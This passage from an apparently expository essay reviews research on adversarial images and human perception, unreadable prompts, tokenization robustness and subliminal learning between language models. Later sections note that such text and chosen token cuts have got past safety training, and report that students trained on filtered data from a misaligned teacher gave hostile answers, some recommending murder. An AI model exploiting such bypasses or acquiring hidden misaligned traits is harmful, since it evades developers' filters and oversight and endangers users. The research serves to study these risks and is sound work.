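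Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, one version of an omelet photograph was altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck", and people were asked which looked more like a cat. They tended to choose the version altered toward "cat". When asked which looked more like a truck, they tended to choose the other version, so they were not simply choosing the less distorted picture.

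The effect was reliable but small. At 2/255, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers had not used to make the changes. If both guessed whenever they didn't respond to the change, people responded to it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%. People rarely mislabeled the pictures when they saw them one at a time, even at 16/255.

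So we can't say that people don't perceive these patterns at all. But premise (2) is about describing the pattern, and a slight tendency to find one omelet more cat-like doesn't enable anyone to do that. The edges in the picture may be part of what influences people, since they found changes made with transformers more convincing than changes made with convolutional networks, and the transformers' changes followed the edges more closely. However, the correlation between people's choices and the strength of those edges was only 0.16.

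### Guessing what a machine will answer

People might also be able to work out which label a machine will give a picture. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this in eight online experiments with 1,800 people. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns that AlexNet, an early convolutional network, confidently labeled "bagel" or "pinwheel", and others looked like television static. Most were not faintly altered photographs. In seven of the experiments, people guessed the machine's label. In the first, they chose between that label and a random one from the same set, and 98% of them did better than chance.

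That figure counts everyone who did better than guessing, however slightly. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Pictures | Number of choices | Mean agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
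| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, the alternatives to the network's label shared the picture's most obvious property. For example, the choices for a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano were volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. People in this experiment agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time, apparently because they could rule out labels by color and shape. The network, by contrast, was over 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available. In another experiment, with newly generated static, people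 did no better than chance on any picture.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that networks often rely on features people "can see but ignore". Zhou and Firestone had suggested that the limits of eyesight might be a sufficient explanation for faint changes, such as the one that turned the panda into a gibbon, and they doubted that people could find a gibbon in that picture even when given the choice. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main explanation in general, because the same method produced both pictures that people could decipher and ones they could not. Both may be right, since people can easily see abstract patterns but not a change of 1/255.

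Zhou and Firestone also distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose a label, so it cannot express this difference. The distinction also limits what the experiments show about evidence, because someone who picks the more cat-like omelet has noticed a resemblance but has not accepted it as a reason to believe the picture contains a cat.

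### Changes designed with robust networks

People respond much more strongly when the attack is designed with an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed with an ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect, but changes of the same size designed with an adversarially trained version led people to give a different answer from the original about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people reported it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

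These changes were much larger than the usual 8/255. Their total length was up to 30, or about 8% of the full range per value if spread evenly. The result still supports the distinction between robust and non-robust features, because a network that can no longer rely on fragile patterns relies more on patterns that people also use.

The overlap is far from complete. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. The four classifiers in the study agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of these choices, while a person's choice matched the majority view of the other participants about 86% of the time.

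The figures are near 50% partly because of the experiment's design. Each choice agrees with one of the two classifiers and disagrees with the other, so the four rates have to average about 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers that they had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose these pictures to divide robust classifiers. Still, adversarial training constrains a network only near its training pictures, and elsewhere its categories can differ from people's.

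### Fragile parts of recognizable things

A pattern that looks meaningless when an attack adds it to another picture may be easier to describe where it normally occurs. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as the texture of a dog's nose. They call these features entangled with robust ones. Alternatively, non-robust features may respond to accidents of the dataset that are unrelated to what people see.

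To test this, they combined two methods from Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a network on a fixed-target set, then tested it on pictures filtered through an adversarially trained network to leave only robust features. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the new network should score below chance, because it had learned to match the visible content of its training pictures to the wrong labels.

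It scored above chance on both datasets. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where guessing gives 11.1%, its accuracy was between 21.8% and 24.4%, depending on how robust the filtering network was. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, it was between 11.1% and 14.3%. These scores probably understate the overlap, since the wrong labels lowered them. But they do not establish that *many* non-robust features are entangled, and the paper concludes only that "at least some" are.

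The dog's nose is also an illustration, not a pattern that Springer and colleagues found in a network. An engineer who found such a pattern could say which part of the animal it belongs to, but might still not know how the network will respond to it. For example, the network might react to a trace of nose texture on a ship, where no person would see a nose.

### Artifacts and the riddle of induction

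Whether people can detect these patterns is a separate question from whether a model is mistaken to use them. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that we cannot answer the second question until we know where the patterns come from. Researchers had been debating whether the patterns were real features of the data or noise. Buckner adds that some may be artifacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

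Artifacts can carry real information. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to change pitch because of the Doppler effect. Someone who doesn't know about the effect may conclude that the horn itself changed, but someone who does can use the shift to estimate the train's speed.

Buckner also uses the Gibbs phenomenon, which occurs when we approximate a sudden jump by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 at *x* = 0, the sum of the first *n* waves is

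(4/π) · [sin *x* + (sin 3*x*)/3 + … + (sin (2*n* − 1)*x*)/(2*n* − 1)].

Just after the jump, this sum rises to about 1.18, although the signal never exceeds 1. Going from 5 waves to 125 moves the peak 25 times closer to the jump but hardly lowers it. The overshoot therefore reliably shows where the jump is, but is misleading about the signal's height. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help someone time the beat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

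If some non-robust features are like this, using them is not wrong in itself. Buckner connects this point to a puzzle about induction, which is drawing general conclusions from observed cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called something "grue" if it is green before some future time *t* or blue after it. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so our observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet only the first seems reasonable to use for predicting the color of emeralds after *t*.

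Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because our practices of classifying and justifying are built around it. W. V. Quine replied that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that tracks properties useful to our ancestors, which is some reason to trust it. Buckner points out that this does not show other properties are unreliable. Quine himself expected mature sciences to abandon our intuitive categories gradually. Some birds see real differences in plumage color that people cannot. If a pattern that people cannot see predicts well, anyone who calls its use an error is assuming, without argument, that human categories set the standard. This objection goes further than Ilyas and colleagues' remark that adversarial vulnerability is a human-centered notion, because it raises the possibility that our categories are not the best ones for science.

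Buckner thinks that discarding predictive patterns has a downside and that using them without understanding them is dangerous. He does not conclude that models should use every such pattern.

### Replies to Buckner

One reply is that a mistake need not be a departure from human judgment. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* gives the example of prime numbers, since whether a number is prime does not depend on what people say in a hurry. Photographs are a harder case because people supply the labels. Even so, altering the photograph of the dog did not change the dog, so "tabby cat" is a false description of what the camera recorded. Buckner can accept this, because a reasonable use of evidence can still produce a false answer. For example, a doctor may be right to rely on a blood test and still reach a wrong diagnosis because someone tampered with the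 sample.

Some non-robust features, such as Goh's mixtures of a useful feature with a useless one, are poor even when judged only by how well they predict. Buckner agrees that these are unwanted artifacts and compares them to grue. His argument also does not justify using Nakkiran's model-specific flaws, which carry no information about the labels of real pictures.

The findings on entanglement also suggest that humans may be able to understand more of these patterns than Buckner's comparison with "alien" perception implies. This narrows his argument but doesn't refute it, because it requires only that some useful patterns be beyond human understanding.

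A stronger reply to Buckner starts from his own point that what counts as an artifact can depend on our purpose. If people use a classifier to find out what they would call the thing in a picture, human categories set the standard. If scientists use a network to predict how a protein folds, the standard is the protein's actual shape, whether or not people can see the patterns that reveal it. His argument is therefore much stronger for scientific prediction than for naming things in pictures.

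He also proposes ways to identify artifacts. One is to apply very different methods to the same data and put more trust in features that keep appearing. By this test, Li and colleagues' finding that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained without labels counts against those features. Comparing similar networks would be less informative because they could share an artifact. Another way is to find out what produces the pattern. Early image generators left a visible checkerboard texture in their pictures. Researchers used knowledge of how the generators worked, which was needed to find the cause, to trace the texture to a setting in one of the processing steps, and then learned to reduce it.

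### Describing a pattern or limiting its effect

When people can describe a pattern, they can add it to the specification. A classifier might identify hummingbirds partly by the feeders in the background, an example from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. An engineer who discovers this can require the model to ignore feeders and check it on pictures of feeders without hummingbirds. Premise (2) would then no longer hold for that pattern. The same approach may work for entangled features if someone can identify the part of the object they belong to.

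People might also learn to describe patterns that mean nothing to them now. Zhou and Firestone found that people got better at matching television static to labels over eight trials. But all eight pictures were visible throughout, so people may have improved by eliminating those they had already matched. Even if practice helps people recognize a pattern, they still have to put it into words before it can go into a specification.

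A specification can indirectly limit the effect of a pattern that nobody can describe, by using a perturbation set. The engineer then needs either a way to show that the network meets the limit or some knowledge of what happens inside it, because she cannot work out from the task description which inputs to check. This need is greater if Buckner is right that some of these patterns are worth keeping, because people will want the model to keep using a pattern they cannot describe and will have to find another way to tell when it is misleading.

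## Whether language models respond to signals people cannot read

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing, but replacing even one letter in a text is a visible change. If language models respond to signals that people cannot read, those signals must take some other form. Researchers have looked for them in strings that resemble noise, in the way software splits text into tokens, and in lists of numbers that one model writes and another is trained on.

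### Text that looks like noise

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, rewrote plain sentences as strings that look like gibberish to people. One sentence describes a girl who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14. The rewritten version contains the same numbers and most of the nouns, but out of order and mixed with stray punctuation, fragments of code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

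They counted a string as equivalent to a sentence if models could translate it back. For a plain sentence *S*, they looked for the string *x* with the highest value of

Σ log *P*(*S* | *x*, *t*),

where *P* is the probability that a model outputs exactly *S* when it receives *x* and an instruction *t*, such as a request to translate. The sum runs over the instructions and two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The search started with the words of the sentence in random order, with symbols inserted, and then changed one token at a time, keeping the changes that helped most.

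This definition uses models' responses to determine whether two texts mean the same thing, and the responses do not always indicate a match. When Duan and colleagues asked for translations of the finished strings, the output matched the original exactly for 56% of the passages in one dataset and 66% in another.

Duan and colleagues mainly tested whether models could answer plain-English questions about a passage they were given only in unreadable form. One set of passages, SynContextQA, contains facts about invented companies and people, so a model cannot answer from memory. The other, SimGSM8K, consists of 100 easy arithmetic word problems. For comparison, they also tested the text the search started from, which is the passage's words in random order with added symbols.

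| Questions | Models | Plain text | Shuffled words | Unreadable text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The two used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Five others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Arithmetic | The two used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic | Five others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The search did not use the five other models, which included GPT-4o. Their accuracy of 0.80 on the invented facts shows that the strings do more than exploit quirks of two particular networks. The transfer of adversarial images between networks shows the same thing about those images. Accuracy varied considerably, with Llama-3-70B reaching 0.93 and the smaller Llama-3-8B only 0.63.

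Many of the questions about invented facts require little more than picking out a name. The arithmetic problems are harder to answer that way, because the model has to work out which number goes with which object. On these problems, the five models scored 0.54 on the unreadable text, twice their score on shuffled words but far below their 0.88 on plain text. The search therefore preserved some of the information about how the words fit together but lost a lot of it.

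Duan and colleagues tested which tokens the models relied on by removing one at a time and measuring how much the model's final internal representation changed. Tokens from the original sentence generally mattered more than the others. The representation of the unreadable passage also became more like that of the plain one as the model processed the question, so the question seems to help the model put the words in order. Performance was much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search.

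This makes the strings less mysterious than they look. A person can also find "7", "5" and "starfish" in the example, and might solve some of the problems with patience. Duan and colleagues tested only models, so the size of the gap between models and people is unclear. The model recovers roughly what a person would have understood from the plain sentence, whereas the model shown the altered photograph of the dog responded to something that contradicted what people saw. The strings are more like the abstract patterns that AlexNet labeled "bagel" and "pinwheel", which people found strange but could partly decipher. Unreadable text can also do harm. Duan and colleagues note that other researchers have used it to make models produce content that their developers had trained them to refuse.

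Duan and colleagues also trained base models, which had learned only to continue text, on 1,000 instructions made unreadable and paired with plain-language answers. A grading model rated their responses better than those of models trained on the plain instructions 47% to 52% of the time, so the two groups performed about equally well.

The models may have learned much of the behavior from the answers in the training data, which would weaken the evidence that the strings work as instructions. On a broad set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on either plain or unreadable instructions, and 0.582 when the instructions were blank. Unreadable instructions made a clearer difference for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 with them and 0.631 with blank ones.

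The better evidence comes from arithmetic, where models trained on unreadable problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% for models trained on plain ones. The unreadable problems therefore share some regularities that a model can learn.

### Cutting the same text into different tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, learns from a large body of text which pieces often occur together. It then cuts a given text the same way every time. Its vocabulary usually allows other cuts, so "cat" could be one token, or "c" and "at", or three separate letters. People see the same word in each case, and no task description mentions the difference. Changing the tokenization is therefore a clean test of whether an implementation detail affects behavior, because the model's input changes while the text stays the same.

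In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to respond to requests) on 20 benchmarks, with the English text cut into tokens in unusual ways. With random cuts, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance on average, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With the text cut into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. The models tolerated these cuts well, given that they had seen almost nothing like them in training.

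Base models did much worse. When one received a recipe request split into single characters, its reply began "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues found that word recognition did not explain the difference. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B could both repeat words split in unusual ways, scoring 90.8% and 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell such words from real misspellings, scoring 48.2% and 55.8% where guessing would give 50%.

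Their explanation is that both versions treat the text as full of spelling mistakes. A base model continues text in the same style, so its output has mistakes too. An instruction-tuned model has learned to write a fluent reply whatever the request looks like. To support this, the researchers did the instruction-tuning without the markers that separate a request from its reply, and the share of correctly spelled words in the output fell from 79% to 7%.

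An unusual tokenization can even improve a model's accuracy. The Llama-3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which correspond to billions, millions, thousands and units. This change alone raised Llama's accuracy in adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. The rules of arithmetic are the same for both groupings, so someone who knew only the task could not have predicted either figure.

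Models tolerate unusual tokenization less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages. When the text was split into tokens at random, Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% of its normal performance on average, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. Zheng and colleagues had found a loss of about 12% for the same Llama model in English, though they used different benchmarks and a different method of splitting the text.

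Unusual cuts normally produce more tokens, so the longer input might be what harms performance. Ghosh and Jyothi checked this with cuts that made the input at most 5% longer. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions for eight of the 24 languages in that test.

| Language | Normal cuts | Unusual cuts, nearly the same length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% |
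| French | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Spanish | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% |

Accuracy fell by about 2.8 points on average across the 24 languages, so length is not the whole explanation. Models were generally more sensitive in languages that the tokenizer normally breaks into many small pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that these languages may also have less training text and fewer tokens in the vocabulary, and their study cannot separate these causes.

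Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B (training it further) on English questions cut into tokens in many different ways improved its accuracy but did not make it noticeably less dependent on the tokenizer. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.8% with random cuts and from 78.3% to 81.8% with normal cuts, so the relative loss from random cuts barely changed, going from 8.5% to 8.6%.

These results support the claim that a task description leaves out details that affect behavior, but they are not evidence for non-robust features, because a cut between "c" and "at" does not help predict the right answer. The model does worse because the input is unlike its training data, so the effect comes from the network and its tokenizer. Random cuts are also like random noise in a picture, not a carefully chosen perturbation. Ghosh and Jyothi cite research in which deliberately chosen cuts got past models' safety training, so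 models that tolerate random cuts on average can still fail on particular ones. Most users cannot choose the cuts, however, because the tokenizer makes them automatically.

### Learning to prefer owls from lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use this process, called distillation, to make smaller models or pass on abilities, and they usually filter the teacher's outputs first to remove anything unwanted. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits even from filtered data that appears unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

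1. Tell GPT-4.1 nano, in a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation), that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and collect 30,000 replies.
3. Discard every reply that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the instruction about owls. This model is the student.
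5. Ask the student to name its favorite animal, in 50 different wordings.

GPT-4.1 nano named owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterward. The researchers repeated the experiment with four other animals and five trees, and each student shifted toward its teacher's favorite. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favorite did not shift this way, so training on numbers alone was not the cause. Training on numbers from teachers with other favorites did not make students name the target animal more often either, and often made them name it less. Short pieces of code also transmitted preferences, even after the researchers had removed all code that seemed to refer to the animal or tree.

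Traits more serious than a liking for owls also passed to the student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Earlier research had found that this kind of training makes models broadly misaligned, so that they give harmful or hostile answers in unrelated conversations. They then had the fine-tuned model write lists of numbers, and discarded any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

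A student trained on the remaining lists gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers. The rate stayed below 1% for students of two control teachers, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes.

The researchers also tested worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which are closer to the data that developers use. They kept only solutions that had correct answers and that GPT-4.1 judged harmless, discarding 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, and some of them recommended murder or eliminating humanity.

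The number lists probably did not contain hints that the filters missed. They used only 16 characters, none of them letters. A language model that examined the data for hidden traits did no better than chance. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher also did not reliably affect a student built on Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model, although each model could transmit preferences to copies of itself. If the numbers had referred to owls in some generally understandable way, a different model should have been able to use the reference.

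GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, since each could affect the other. Cloud and colleagues cite an interview in which an OpenAI developer said that these two models started from the same weights and that GPT-4.1 nano did not.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data could transmit a trait. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights θ₀. The teacher takes one small training step of size ε in a direction **d** that lowers some loss *L*. For example, *L* might be low when a model names owls. The student then takes one step toward imitating the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs *x*.

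Let *J*(*x*) be the matrix that describes how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about ε*J*(*x*)**d**. If the student reduces the squared difference, its step points in the direction

**s** ≈ 2ε · E[*J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*)**d**].

The dot product of the two directions is therefore

**s** · **d** ≈ 2ε · E[‖*J*(*x*)**d**‖²],

which is an average of squares and cannot be negative. Unless it is zero, a small enough step by the student also lowers *L*, the teacher's loss. The inputs *x* can be anything, because the result depends on how the network's weights affect its outputs and not on what the inputs mean.

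If the two models start with different weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the teacher's training. Imitation then mainly moves the student toward the teacher's original state, so the argument no longer guarantees that *L* will fall.

The theorem covers a single small step in which the student sees the teacher's full outputs. In the experiments, students took many steps and saw only sampled text that the researchers had filtered. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it does not predict that the student would choose owls 60% of the time. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the exact conditions for subliminal learning in practice are unknown.

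They also demonstrated the effect in a much simpler network, which had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and 50 extra outputs with no assigned purpose. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student, which began with the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It could then recognize digits well without having trained on digit pictures or labels. This failed when the student began with different weights, unless the researchers first trained it to imitate the teacher's initial state.

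*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this small network in more detail. Both sets of outputs depend on the same hidden layers, so training the student's extra outputs also changes what its digit outputs receive. The number of extra outputs limits how much the student can learn this way. According to their analysis, noise works better than real pictures because it activates the shared layers more broadly.

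### Whether the cause is low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, so many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps each original weight matrix *W*₀ fixed and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be, and α controls its size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transmission was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between. A preference for cats was transmitted most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

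It also depended heavily on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt states that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues trained students with this prompt, with a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI, or with no system prompt, then tested each student under all three conditions. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves. Before training, the figure was 8.9%.

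| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A student trained with the Qwen prompt named wolves half the time with that prompt and 12.9% of the time without it. Some of the differences between columns come from the prompts themselves, since students trained with either of the other two prompts named wolves 19% to 20% of the time when tested with the ChatGPT prompt. But large increases occurred only when the training and test prompts matched. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by applying the correction only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the prompt. Applying it everywhere else did very little.

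The claim about low-rank fine-tuning has not held up as a general explanation. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference by adding a fixed vector to its internal activity while it wrote the numbers, instead of prompting it. The student still acquired the preference when they fine-tuned all its weights. The method also worked in Llama and Phi models, where ordinary subliminal learning from a prompted teacher had not. They cite a separate study by Feng, who found the effect at every rank after adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data.

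Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a small base model. Their teacher models had acquired the preference through ordinary fine-tuning, without such vectors. Low-rank adaptation is therefore not necessary for subliminal learning, although Nief and colleagues may well be right that it matters for the models and settings they tested. It is harder to judge whether low-rank adaptation contributed to the original results with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

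The experiments also show that subliminal learning can occur without an adaptive optimizer, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, Blank and colleagues had argued that such an optimizer was necessary. Morgulis and Hewitt, Nief and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all found subliminal learning with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate, which may explain why others had missed it.

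### Transmission between different models

Tang and colleagues also tested how similar teacher and student have to be. They used families of small models whose developers had separately varied the starting weights, the order of the training data or the training text itself. For each combination of teacher and student, they trained many students under different settings, along with control students that learned from numbers written by a model with no added preference. They then counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

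| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
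| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row, preferences passed between models more often than chance would explain. In the fourth row, for instance, 5,010 students beat every control, when chance alone would produce more than 586 only 5% of the time. Transmission therefore does not require shared starting weights, although earlier failures between unrelated models had suggested that it did. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transmission must happen but does not rule it out otherwise.

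The median increase in Pythia fell from 35.3 points when the teacher and student were the same model to less than one point when both their starting weights and data order differed. These medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. In most practical settings, a closely related teacher is likely to be a much greater concern than an unrelated one.

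Tang and colleagues also compared copies of Pythia-160M saved at different points in its original training. Some were better at passing on preferences as teachers than at picking them up as students. Swapping teacher and student could change the size of the effect considerably, so a failed test in one direction does not rule out an effect in the other.

In a second kind of distillation, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But these probabilities include one for the word "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. Removing animal names from the training loss greatly reduced the effect, so a large part of the signal came from those names rather than from anything hidden. Filtering the text had not removed this signal because the filter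 checked only the words that appeared.

### What the numbers contain

The teacher's preference for owls must change the numbers somehow, or the student could not learn the preference from them. The simplest possibility is that the teacher writes some numbers more often than others. Tang and colleagues tested this by recording how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. They then took lists from an ordinary model and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers.

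These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the original effect in three versions of Pythia-160M, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers greatly weakened transmission in GPT-4.1 nano, so order seems to matter more in some models than in others.

The Pythia result makes part of the signal much less obscure. A developer could count how often each number appears and notice that the counts differ from an ordinary model's. She still could not tell from the counts that the numbers would make a student model name a particular animal, because the connection between the numbers and the animal is in the weights.

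Researchers disagree about how that connection arises. A model might have learned a meaningful association, for example between cats and the number nine because of their proverbial nine lives, or the connection could be an accident of the weights. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental ones. Transmission became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1 8B.

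This is good evidence that accidental connections can transmit a preference. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that it does not prove these connections are the only cause in an unaltered model. They also argue from their explanation that teacher and student must begin with the same weights, since otherwise the two models would not share the same accidental connections. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong, although different starting weights may explain why transmission between unrelated models is so weak.

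Other explanations locate the signal in particular parts of the network or the data. According to Morgulis and Hewitt, Zur and colleagues propose that a model has more tokens than dimensions in which to represent them, so it cannot raise the probability of "owl" without also raising that of certain unrelated numbers. This closely resembles superposition. Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasize the few positions in a list where teachers with different favorites would choose different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears if the student does not train on those positions.

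People cannot read the signal in a teacher's numbers, but Morgulis and Hewitt's experiments show that they can sometimes recover it with access to a suitable model. They added a single vector to an otherwise unchanged model and trained only that vector to reproduce the numbers from one of their teachers. The trained vector closely resembled the one they had added to the teacher. When they added it to the model during ordinary conversation, another language model could accurately describe the hidden preference from the responses. This worked for teachers they had altered with a vector, but may not work for others. Hadley and Gultepe failed to train such a vector on numbers from teachers that had received their preference through a prompt.

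### How subliminal learning differs from adversarial examples

An adversarial example affects a trained network through its input, and the network behaves normally again when the input changes. Subliminal signals act through training data and alter the weights, so their effect remains when the data is no longer present. Cloud and colleagues also tested whether the signals work without training, by placing the number lists in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt. The model did not become more likely to name the target animal, even when the prompt contained the whole dataset. Subliminal learning is therefore not evidence that a model in use responds to hidden signals in its input.

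The closest parallel in images is the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, which Morgulis and Hewitt call the clearest precursor. In both cases, a second network learns from patterns that a first network left in the data and people do not notice. But the faint patterns in the relabeled pictures helped to classify real photographs, and networks with other architectures could learn them. The number lists contain information about the teacher, not about owls, and students unlike the teacher can barely use it. In this respect, subliminal learning resembles a model-specific flaw more than a non-robust feature, though closely related models share the flaw.

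Cloud and colleagues draw the same contrast with non-robust features and suggest superposition as a possible cause. If the direction representing owls overlaps with directions the numbers activate, training on the numbers could strengthen both.

Subliminal learning also extends the argument about specifications from a model's inputs to its training data. A developer might require that the data contain only correctly formatted numbers with no sinister associations. The lists from the misaligned teacher met that requirement, and the student trained on them still became misaligned. In an earlier summary of their work, *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues suggested that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle".

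They call for safety evaluations that go beyond behavior by monitoring a model's internal mechanisms and tracking where models and training data came from. The case for tracking origins is strong because the relationship between teacher and student affected transmission so much. Testing the teacher's behavior is less reliable, since Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how their own training documents had expressed the preference.

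Testing the student has limits too. In the wolf experiment, the student named wolves half the time under the system prompt it had trained with, but 12.9% of the time without it. An evaluator who left out the prompt could easily have missed the stronger preference.

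## What tests and proofs about behavior can establish

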